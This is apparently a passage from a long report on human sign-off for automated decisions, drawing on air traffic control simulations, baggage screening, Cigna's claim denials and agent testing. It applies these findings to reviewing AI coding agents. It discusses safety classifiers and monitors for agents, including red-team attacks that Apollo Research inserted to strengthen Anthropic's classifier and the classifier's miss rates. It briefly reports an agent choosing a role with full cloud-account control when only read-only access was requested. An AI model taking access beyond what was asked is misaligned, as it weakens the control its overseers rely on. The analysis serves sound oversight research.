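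A company could test the design by randomly giving testers either the old or the new prompt and planting one dangerous command in each session. If testers using the old prompt caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's test, about 100 testers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. The company would also need to count refusals of harmless commands and time the answers, because a longer prompt could slow people down or make them refuse every command with a warning.

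## Workload, pace and which decisions reach a person

Even a well-designed prompt helps only if the reviewer has time to read it and knows enough about the surrounding work to judge it. Reviewers who get too many prompts don't have that time, while those who get too few may lose track of the work between prompts. Sending people fewer decisions can therefore help or hurt, depending on what they do in between.

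Overload shortens each check and can also create more work. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of air traffic controllers responding to short-notice conflict alerts. About half of the controllers' solutions led to further conflicts and alerts.

Underload is harder to notice because no backlog forms. The person has plenty of time for each decision but may no longer know what led to it.

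### NASA's simulations of highly automated control

A NASA simulation in early 2010 produced both problems within four days. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes four three-hour runs in which 12 controllers took turns at eight high-altitude sectors. The scenarios contained 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, and the busiest sector reached 62 at once, where the normal limit is 18.

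Nobody could control that many aircraft by hand. Software looked for conflicts, resolved most of them and sent the new instructions straight to the aircraft by data link. It also handed flights from one sector to the next. The controllers routed aircraft around storms, kept arrivals on schedule and dealt with the conflicts the software passed to them.

Homola, Martin and colleagues, in *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, give the rule for which conflicts reached a controller. Between ten and three minutes before a predicted loss of separation, the software looked for a solution. It sent the solution without asking if it stayed within these limits:

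- a turn of 60 degrees or less
- a change of altitude of less than 2,200 feet
- a change of speed of 50 knots or less

If the solution exceeded any of the limits, a box in the conflict list turned yellow and the controller had to resolve the conflict. With less than three minutes left, a separate program chose an emergency turn for one or both aircraft and sent it automatically. The controller then had to put the aircraft back on their routes.

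Few conflicts reached the controllers. The software sent 2,237 instructions to resolve conflicts, while the controllers sent 393, or about four an hour in each sector. The controllers sent another 432 that served more than one purpose, which could include resolving a conflict. But they sent 5,059 instructions in all, nearly one a minute in each sector, mostly to keep aircraft on schedule, avoid storms or return aircraft to their routes.

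Their workload depended more on these tasks than on the number of aircraft. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their mental workload at 4.75 on average with storms and 3.67 without. After quiet periods, they called the work "dull and boring" and said they had never had to step in. After busy ones, they called it intense.

### What went wrong at short notice

If nobody had acted, the scenarios would have produced 1,450 losses of separation. Only 42 occurred, but in 34 of them the aircraft came within 4.5 nautical miles of each other. According to Homola and colleagues, the software had either missed each of the 42 or detected it less than three minutes before it happened.

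Climbing and descending aircraft, whose paths are hard to predict, accounted for many of the conflicts that the software detected late. At least one aircraft was climbing or descending in 63% of these conflicts, compared with 25% of those detected early.

In 22 of the 42 cases, an emergency turn either caused the loss of separation or didn't prevent it. A turn could send an aircraft toward a third one and set off another emergency turn. Once an aircraft had left its route, the software checked for new conflicts only along the next five minutes of straight flight until the controller gave the aircraft a new route. One controller complained that the software turned an aircraft right while it was turning left to avoid traffic.

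The software sent a conflict to a controller only if the solution was drastic enough, regardless of how uncertain the predicted flight paths were. A gentle turn based on a poor prediction could therefore go out without review. The software often detected dangerous cases too late for anyone to review them. Controllers couldn't make up for what it missed, since they said finding conflicts without it would have been almost impossible.

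After runs with little to do, controllers could name tasks they would rather have done themselves. Of the 17 responses that named any, 13 included approving climbs and descents, the maneuvers the software predicted least accurately. After busy runs, controllers asked in 12 of 13 responses for the software to put aircraft back on their routes. Controllers generally accepted responsibility for conflicts they intervened in, but one called responsibility a "VERY grey area" if the computer left only a minute or two to act.

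Prevot, Mercer and colleagues report in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* that NASA then revised the software and procedures and began testing them with the same scenarios. The far-term condition of the 2012 simulation used a later version, with traffic at twice the normal level. The software now also put aircraft back on course after an emergency turn, and controllers could switch it off for individual aircraft.

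In *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues analyzed the conflicts that someone acted on or that ended in a loss of separation. Short-notice conflicts made up 4% of these in the far-term condition and 8% to 13% in the three conditions with less automation. The conditions also differed in traffic and equipment, so the new division of work may not explain the improvement.

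The software was set to act no earlier than eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation, and controllers often acted sooner instead of waiting for it to pass them a conflict. They may have had time to spare, or been trying to stay ahead of heavy traffic. Mercer and colleagues found no evidence that acting early did any harm, but it shows that a rule for dividing work between controllers and software doesn't fully determine who does the work.

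### Delegating whole flights

Researchers at Delft and the Maastricht air traffic control center have tried dividing the work by flight. Software fully controls some aircraft, and the controller handles the rest by hand. The controller therefore keeps practicing the whole job instead of mostly checking the software's output.

In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), six Maastricht controllers each worked the same 104 flights for about an hour and a half. The display suggested whether the controller or the software should handle each flight, but the controllers could delegate any flight or take it back at any time. Most of them largely ignored the suggestions. They delegated flights for 77% of the total flight time but gave 51% of the instructions themselves. They often took over a flight for less than a minute, for example to give it a shortcut that the software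 couldn't give, and then handed it back.

Delegating more flights did not clearly reduce the workload the controllers reported, but traffic was fairly light to begin with. All six said they paid less attention to delegated flights, though they knew they were still responsible for them. The software left controllers to handle conflicts between a delegated flight and a manual one. One controller missed such a conflict until an alert went off. The controller explained that the delegated aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (delegated flights were shown in blue).

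In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) suspected that delegated flights drop out of a controller's mental picture. They also point out that controllers already pay little attention to trouble-free flights, so delegating only those saves little work. Removing harmless permission prompts likewise saves little work. A developer who approves 90 of them an hour, at two seconds each, would save three minutes an hour.

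The choice of which flights to assign to the software therefore matters. In later experiments for his doctoral thesis, de Rooij found that controllers largely agreed on which flights were the simplest and the most complex. A flight's complexity depended mostly on how it might interact with other flights. Controllers preferred a division of work based on those interactions to one based on traffic flows, and it was slightly more efficient.

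### Help triggered by the controller's decisions

Another option is to leave the controller in charge until their decisions start to cause problems. IJtsma and colleagues built a system at Delft that counted "self-complicating" decisions, which created new conflicts when a better solution was available. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the run, the software began offering advice for 30 seconds. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory before the software carried it out.

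Eighteen students and staff took part, and the researchers excluded two who performed much worse than the others. With the most sensitive setting, advice was available 24% of the time and participants created about eight new conflicts per run, fewer than with the least sensitive setting or with no advice. The software working alone created three. Participants accepted about 85% of the advice.

But the participants' workload did not fall significantly, and they found more frequent help more frustrating. Some had deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses, planning to turn one of them later. The software had no information about this plan, so it treated the conflict as a mistake and proposed something else. In runs with the most sensitive setting, the only loss of separation came after a participant rejected the software's advice, so the person's plan wasn't always better.

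A coding tool could make the same mistake. A developer who deletes a test may be careless or may be about to replace it. When someone seems to be struggling, software should probably ask what they are trying to do before it takes over.

### CODA and the timing of a handover

The assistant in the European project CODA is meant to act before the controller gets into difficulty. It predicts traffic, upcoming tasks and the controller's mental state, then proposes flights for software to handle. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller must approve each proposal. At the higher level, the software takes selected flights and the controller can take them back.

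Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports the final results of a simulation in Madrid in March 2025, including better vigilance and situational awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Bonelli doesn't say how large the improvements were, and only four controllers took part, so one or two people could account for any of them.

The project combined physiological measurements, including brain activity, with questionnaires and simulator logs. A higher vigilance score on these measures doesn't show that controllers would catch more wrong decisions by the software. CODA predicted vigilance and stress less accurately than workload and fatigue, which makes it harder to time help for a controller whose attention is about to slip. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers still had to monitor the flights they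 had handed over.

CODA's designers also asked controllers when work should change hands. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, report on three workshops held in 2023 and 2024, which included eight instructors with more than 15 years' experience each. The design they discussed rates traffic, tasks and the controller's need for support from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and in the near future. It combines the two ratings for each factor:

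score = *w* × current rating + (1 − *w*) × predicted rating

Here *w* is the weight given to the present. If *w* is 0.5, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give a score of 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines whether the assistant offers to take over routine tasks. The assistant offers more help only after that score has stayed above one threshold for a set time, and withdraws only after it has stayed below a different one. This keeps tasks from switching repeatedly between the person and the assistant.

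In one version, the assistant took over a task unless the controller objected within five seconds. The controllers found this much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back any time before the assistant started it. They asked to see changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan the traffic, and said three minutes would be uncomfortable.

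They also thought the type of task was not enough to decide who should do it. Under the resulting rules, software may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but the controller decides on any speed change meant to keep two aircraft apart. This is nearly the reverse of NASA's 2010 arrangement, in which software resolved most conflicts and people did much of the routine work. The workshops collected opinions on a design and did not measure performance, so they can't show which arrangement is safer.

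### Rare targets, planted items and breaks

Airport baggage screeners have a more extreme version of the reviewer's problem, since hardly any bag contains a weapon. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and others traced this increase mainly to people requiring stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, as signal detection theory predicts.

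People miss more threats when threats are rare, even after training. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and co-authors tested 125 new US screeners on simulated bags. The screeners detected threats better when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. A block of bags with many threats and immediate feedback improved their detection when threats became rare again.

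Airports also plant test items during real work. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener then learns that it was a test. A similar method could work for people reviewing the actions of AI agents. If a reviewer sees 600 actions a day and three are dangerous, adding 30 harmless imitations of dangerous actions would raise the share that should be refused from 0.5% to about 5%. The reviewer would have 30 more items to check, and the software would have to prevent the imitations from running.

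European rules generally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review before they do something else. Breaks have a drawback when the work can't stop, because someone else has to take over. In NASA's 2010 simulation, 31% of the losses of separation happened in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's one-hour shift, which make up 22% of the shift. With only 42 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a new controller needs time to learn the traffic. Coding agents can usually wait while their reviewer takes a break.

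### One hour with several AI agents

Suppose a developer supervises five coding agents that together propose 120 actions an hour. The controller studies suggest ways to organize this work, though none of their participants supervised coding agents.

The developer could give each agent a whole task that doesn't affect the others. If two agents change the same database, each may act sensibly and still damage the other's work. Agents could announce risky steps several minutes ahead, so that the developer has time to learn the context. The developer also needs some time to follow the work as a whole.

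The table shows one way to divide the hour. High-risk actions might include deleting shared data or changing a live system, while low-risk ones might include reading project files. The last two columns cover 100 dangerous actions over many such hours. All the figures are made up for illustration, including the assumption that the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions in a four-minute check and 70% in a one-minute check.

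| Risk | Actions per hour | Review | Minutes | Dangerous actions | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 4 minutes each | 24 | 60 | 54 |
| Medium | 24 | 1 minute each | 24 | 30 | 21 |
| Low | 90 | 6 chosen at random, 1 minute each | 6 | 10 | about 0.5 |
| Following the agents' progress | – | – | 6 | – | – |
| **Total** | **120** | | **60** | **100** | **about 75** |

The developer could instead spend 30 seconds on every action. If checks that brief catch 40% of dangerous actions, sorting by risk catches almost twice as many. But if the risk labels were no better than random, spending the hour as shown in the table would catch only about 22%, and the developer would do better to check every action briefly.

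Let *q* be the share of dangerous actions that the sorting labels low risk. Let *d* be the catch rate for dangerous actions labeled high or medium risk, *s* the catch rate for those labeled low risk, and *b* the catch rate when the developer checks everything briefly. Sorting catches more if:

*q* < (*d* − *b*) ÷ (*d* − *s*)

In the example, *d* is about 83%, *s* about 5% and *b* 40%, so sorting catches more dangerous actions as long as it labels fewer than about 55% of them low risk. If a brief check caught 70%, that limit would fall to about 17%. Sorting therefore has to be much more accurate when dangerous actions are easy to recognize at a glance. The formula counts all dangerous actions equally. If the ones labeled low risk tend to do the most harm, *q* should be their share of the total harm.

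Good sorting also makes dangerous actions less rare among those the developer checks. If one in 200 actions is dangerous overall, about one in 56 of the high- and medium-risk actions would be. The baggage experiments suggest that this would help the developer catch the dangerous ones, although one in 56 is still rare.

The six random checks an hour are too few to show whether the sorting works. At these rates, the developer would find a dangerous action among the low-risk ones about once in 360 hours of review. Running known dangerous actions through the sorting software is much faster and takes none of the reviewer's time. If the software rated 20 out of 200 as low risk, its true error rate on similar actions would probably be between 7% and 15%. The test set should include actions that look routine, such as a cleanup command that affects a shared server. NASA's limits on turns, altitude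 and speed would have passed a test made up only of drastic maneuvers.

The plan also depends on how many high-risk actions arrive. With 12 in an hour instead of six, review would take 84 minutes. The developer could shorten every check, but it would be safer to pause one or two agents until the others' actions have been reviewed.

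## Whether the controller evidence supports human sign-off for AI agents

Most of the detailed evidence on how people review machine proposals comes from air traffic control simulators. Controllers and developers both approve proposals with a click, but controllers are usually much better placed to judge them.

| | Air traffic controller | User of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Regulated training and a license | None needed |
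| Possible actions | Mostly changes of heading, altitude or speed | Almost anything a computer can do |
| Test of success | Aircraft stay 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart | Often none that everyone agrees on |
| Evidence for checking | A radar picture that the advisory software did not produce | Often only the command and the agent's own account |
| Backup | Separate conflict alerts, and collision warnings in the cockpit | Whatever backups, tests and filters someone has set up |
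| Time to decide | Seconds or minutes | Usually as long as the user wants |
| Undoing a mistake | Another instruction, if there is still time | Often possible, but not for a sent email |

The range of possible actions makes a large difference. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), one aircraft has a choice of about 70 headings, in steps of 5 degrees, and 20 altitudes. That makes well over a thousand combinations, but each consists of only two numbers, and a simulator can work out where the aircraft would go. By contrast, a one-line computer command can start a program that does nearly anything.

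The source of the evidence may matter even more. In the Delft experiment with false position reports, participants could discover the error only because the radar didn't match the data behind the advice. A developer who sees only the agent's description of a command has no second source to check it against.

### Which findings carry over

Controllers have an easier checking job than developers in most respects, so their failures are better evidence about developers than their successes are. Licensed controllers lost track of heavy traffic when they only monitored it, and mostly didn't notice. A developer with poorer information and no training in supervision has little reason to trust their own sense that they are keeping up. Strickland's participants kept checking the advice, but their task was much simpler, so it's less safe to generalize from them.

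Failures caused by a lack of time are an exception, because a developer can usually let a prompt wait. If developers still hurry, the pressure probably comes from their own schedule or their employer's demands, both of which can change.

The exact numbers don't carry over to AI agents, because they depended on how each experiment presented the advice and how often it was wrong. The direction of some effects probably does, such as the lower catch rate when errors are rare. A catch rate can't be calculated from an approval rate alone, and because this is a matter of arithmetic, it holds in any setting.

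On balance, the controller research supports asking people to sign off on a few important actions that they have the means to check, but gives very little support to asking them to approve everything. People who have thought hard about the problem disagree about what should replace routine approval.

### Automated checks, with people on the exceptions

Anthropic argues for handing routine review to software. The best argument for this is that people have done the job badly. In Anthropic's test, they approved most of the dangerous commands the classifier blocked. A classifier can also improve in ways a tired reviewer can't. For two weeks, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw,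 the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The classifier can also catch mistakes that look like ordinary work. At Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier detected that the agent had selected a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking "yes".

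The 7% miss rate comes from attacks built to fool the classifier, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary mistakes get through. A bigger problem is that the user never sees the dangerous actions the classifier misses, because manual approval returns only after it has blocked several actions.

Anthropic's advice that people personally review high-stakes production changes covers part of this gap, but its test gives only weak grounds for expecting them to do this well. The advice makes sense if people review a few serious changes far more carefully than a long series of mixed ones. That seems likely, and the high rejection rate for plans is consistent with it, but Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for that kind of review.

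### Keeping people in charge of the plan

In its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026), the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to "left over" designs, in which automation does the routine work and people handle only the rare, complex situations. A controller who rarely intervenes loses the skills that an unusual situation demands. IFATCA wants controllers to keep setting the strategy and making the final decisions, with software assisting them by supplying information. It would accept extra workload from a new tool only if safety and the ability to cope with surprises improved.

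Some of the simulator evidence supports this. For example, controllers who only monitored dense traffic detected conflicts late. But in the NASA trial that hid the traffic until software found a conflict, being called in late didn't clearly slow controllers down.

IFATCA's report gives a professional body's guidance and contains no trial results. Controllers also have an interest in keeping the central role. A person can control only so much traffic by hand, so keeping every decision with a person may mean accepting less traffic.

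IFATCA's argument gives little support to the idea that approval buttons keep humans in control. A developer who answers a hundred prompts an hour is left to check the agent's decisions, which is close to the arrangement IFATCA rejects. Under IFATCA's approach, the developer would decide how to divide up the work, do some of it by hand and use the agent for the parts they understand. The Delft and Maastricht experiments tested something similar, and controllers still paid less attention to the flights they had delegated. The approach would also sacrifice much of the speed that people use agents for, since an agent is most useful when it can work for hours while its user does something else.

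### Blame without control

A more hostile view is that sign-off mainly determines who gets blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. The title refers to holding someone responsible who had limited control over the machine. It comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC summarizes the idea, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

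In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that people can't reliably do the oversight these documents call for. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States overruled an algorithm, they often did so to detain people it had recommended releasing. Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a flawed system look safe and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it.

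Green goes too far in treating this as a general limit on people. Many of the examples are predictions about human behavior, which are hard to check at the time and sometimes impossible to check later. Nobody can find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court. It is much easier to determine whether two aircraft are on course to come too close, and Strickland's participants made fewer errors with software than they or the software made alone. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

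Green's proposed remedy doesn't depend on the general claim. He proposes that a government agency justify in writing its choice to use an algorithm for important decisions, and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A company could apply the first step to its coding agents by measuring its reviewers' catch rate before counting them as a safeguard.

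Developers aren't always in a moral crumple zone. A developer who chose the agent, gave it access to a live database and allowed it to run any Python program has a good deal of control, and deserves some of the blame if the agent deletes something. An employee who must use the agent and meet a quota has much less control, even though the log would show the same approval.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

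The most extreme reported case of fast sign-off comes from health insurance. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), flags claims in which the treatment doesn't match a diagnosis on the company's list, and company doctors then sign the denials.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

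Cigna disputes this account. It told the reporters that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

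It's hard to see how anyone could compare a claim with a written policy in 1.2 seconds. If these denials depend only on whether two codes match, a doctor may not need a patient's full history to confirm one, but a doctor who only confirms the match adds nothing to what the software has done. The reported figures don't show how many denials were wrong, and appeals wouldn't either, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. One patient who did, himself a physician, got his $350 blood test covered seven months after he had it, once an outside reviewer found it necessary.

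Speed targets can affect careful reviewers too. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), former Cigna doctor Debby Day said she kept finding errors in patients' files, such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease, and that her bosses told her to work faster. Catching those errors took time that the targets didn't allow for. Nurses had prepared the files, so her account concerns a different process from PxDx.

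Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' attempt to recover the denied benefits directly, but let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

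The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News, Judge Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue, so he largely took the patients' allegations as true. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how the doctors worked.

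The case is still open. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

Cigna's case fits Green's argument better than Elish's. The patients sued the company, so the doctors who signed haven't taken the blame. Their signatures let Cigna say that a doctor had made each decision.

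### Examining the machine beforehand

A trainee air traffic controller passes a series of tests and then works with more freedom, rather than having a colleague approve every instruction for a whole career. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has begun to test AI agents in a similar way. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes how the project's researchers adapted the five-month first course for NATS trainees, which includes about 30 simulator exercises.

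Two agents each took three 30-minute tests from the course, which the researchers had kept hidden during development. Instructors watched and wrote a report on each run, and a separate assessor gave the final grades for safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighboring sectors. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass.

Neither Falcon nor Hawk passed the tests. In January 2025, Falcon, which searches for the most efficient safe paths, was satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk, which follows rules based on interviews with experts, was unsatisfactory in everything. Hawk's developers then used the assessors' comments to revise it, and when it took the tests again in August 2025, it was satisfactory in everything except safety.

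Falcon never let two aircraft get too close, but the assessors still marked it down on safety. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, and the assessors found several situations in which Falcon hadn't done this. They noted six such failures for Hawk, along with one unsafe instruction, although its aircraft stayed apart too. A count of accidents would have missed these problems, and a perfect record over only 90 minutes is statistically compatible with up to two losses of separation an hour. The assessors learned much more from the test by judging the method as well as the result.

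A comparable standard for a coding agent could require every step to leave the work recoverable, even if the user never looks at it again. Moving old files to a holding folder would meet this standard, but permanently deleting them would not, even if nobody turned out to need them.

Expert grading seems reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and were about as consistent for the agents as for the trainees.

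Passing an exam would still leave a lot uncertain. The course covers only the fundamentals, the researchers left out radio communication and human factors, and human trainees need further training before they get a license. Every significant change to an agent would require another test, as Hawk's revision did. An exam for coding agents would also be much harder to write, because their users ask for things no examiner has thought of. Project Bluebird's researchers present their framework as groundwork for people and machines working together and don't suggest that a pass would end the need for supervision.

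Kent and colleagues add a check on each action to this kind of general test. Their agent, Mallard, simulates every maneuver before issuing it, with different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes of lost communication. If any of these would bring aircraft too close together, it looks for another plan. So far they have tried it only in simplified scenarios. A coding agent could likewise try a database change on a copy first, but it can't test in advance how a customer will react to an email.

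### Where the positions part

These positions are partly compatible. A company could examine an agent before using it, let software check its routine actions, and still have a person decide how the work should be done. The remaining disagreements are about what a person adds, whether anyone can tell in advance when that person is needed, and who is responsible for harm.

A human check is most useful when people catch what the machine misses, which Anthropic's testers rarely did. IFATCA assumes that people will do better. That is reasonable in a control room, where the controller talks to the pilots and has a plan for the sector that may not be available to the software.

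Developers also know what they meant, which the classifier sometimes gets wrong. A prompt such as "Did you also want to delete the shared copies?" uses that knowledge. If the prompt is only a request for permission to run a command, the developer has to repeat the classifier's work, usually less thoroughly. This suggests asking developers what they want and using software to look for danger, though nobody seems to have tested that division of work directly.

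Leaving the exceptions to people also requires software that can recognize them, which NASA's 2010 rule didn't do reliably. It's often easier to recognize an action that could do serious damage than one that is a mistake. Software can usually detect that a command deletes records from a live database, but detecting whether the deletion is a mistake requires information about what the user wanted. Sorting by possible damage is therefore more promising than sorting by how suspicious an action looks, though it will still fail when a damaging script looks harmless. If an organization can't reliably recognize the severe cases in advance, someone has to follow the work closely, as IFATCA recommends, or the agent shouldn't have access to systems where such cases can arise.

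Better experiments could settle much of this, but not who should answer for harm. IFATCA argues that controllers can't reasonably be held fully accountable for opaque automation they didn't help design, and that responsibility should depend on actual control and knowledge. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), which reports on a forum about AI in aviation safety management, takes the more traditional view that human accountability for safety decisions stays the same. The two views conflict when a person accepts bad advice that they had no practical way to check.

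If a health plan promises that a doctor will decide, letting an algorithm decide breaks that promise, even if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than doctors. An organization that owes someone a human decision has to give the reviewer enough time to make one. Nobody has made such a promise about most of a coding agent's actions, and the more important approval may come earlier, when someone decides which systems the agent can access.
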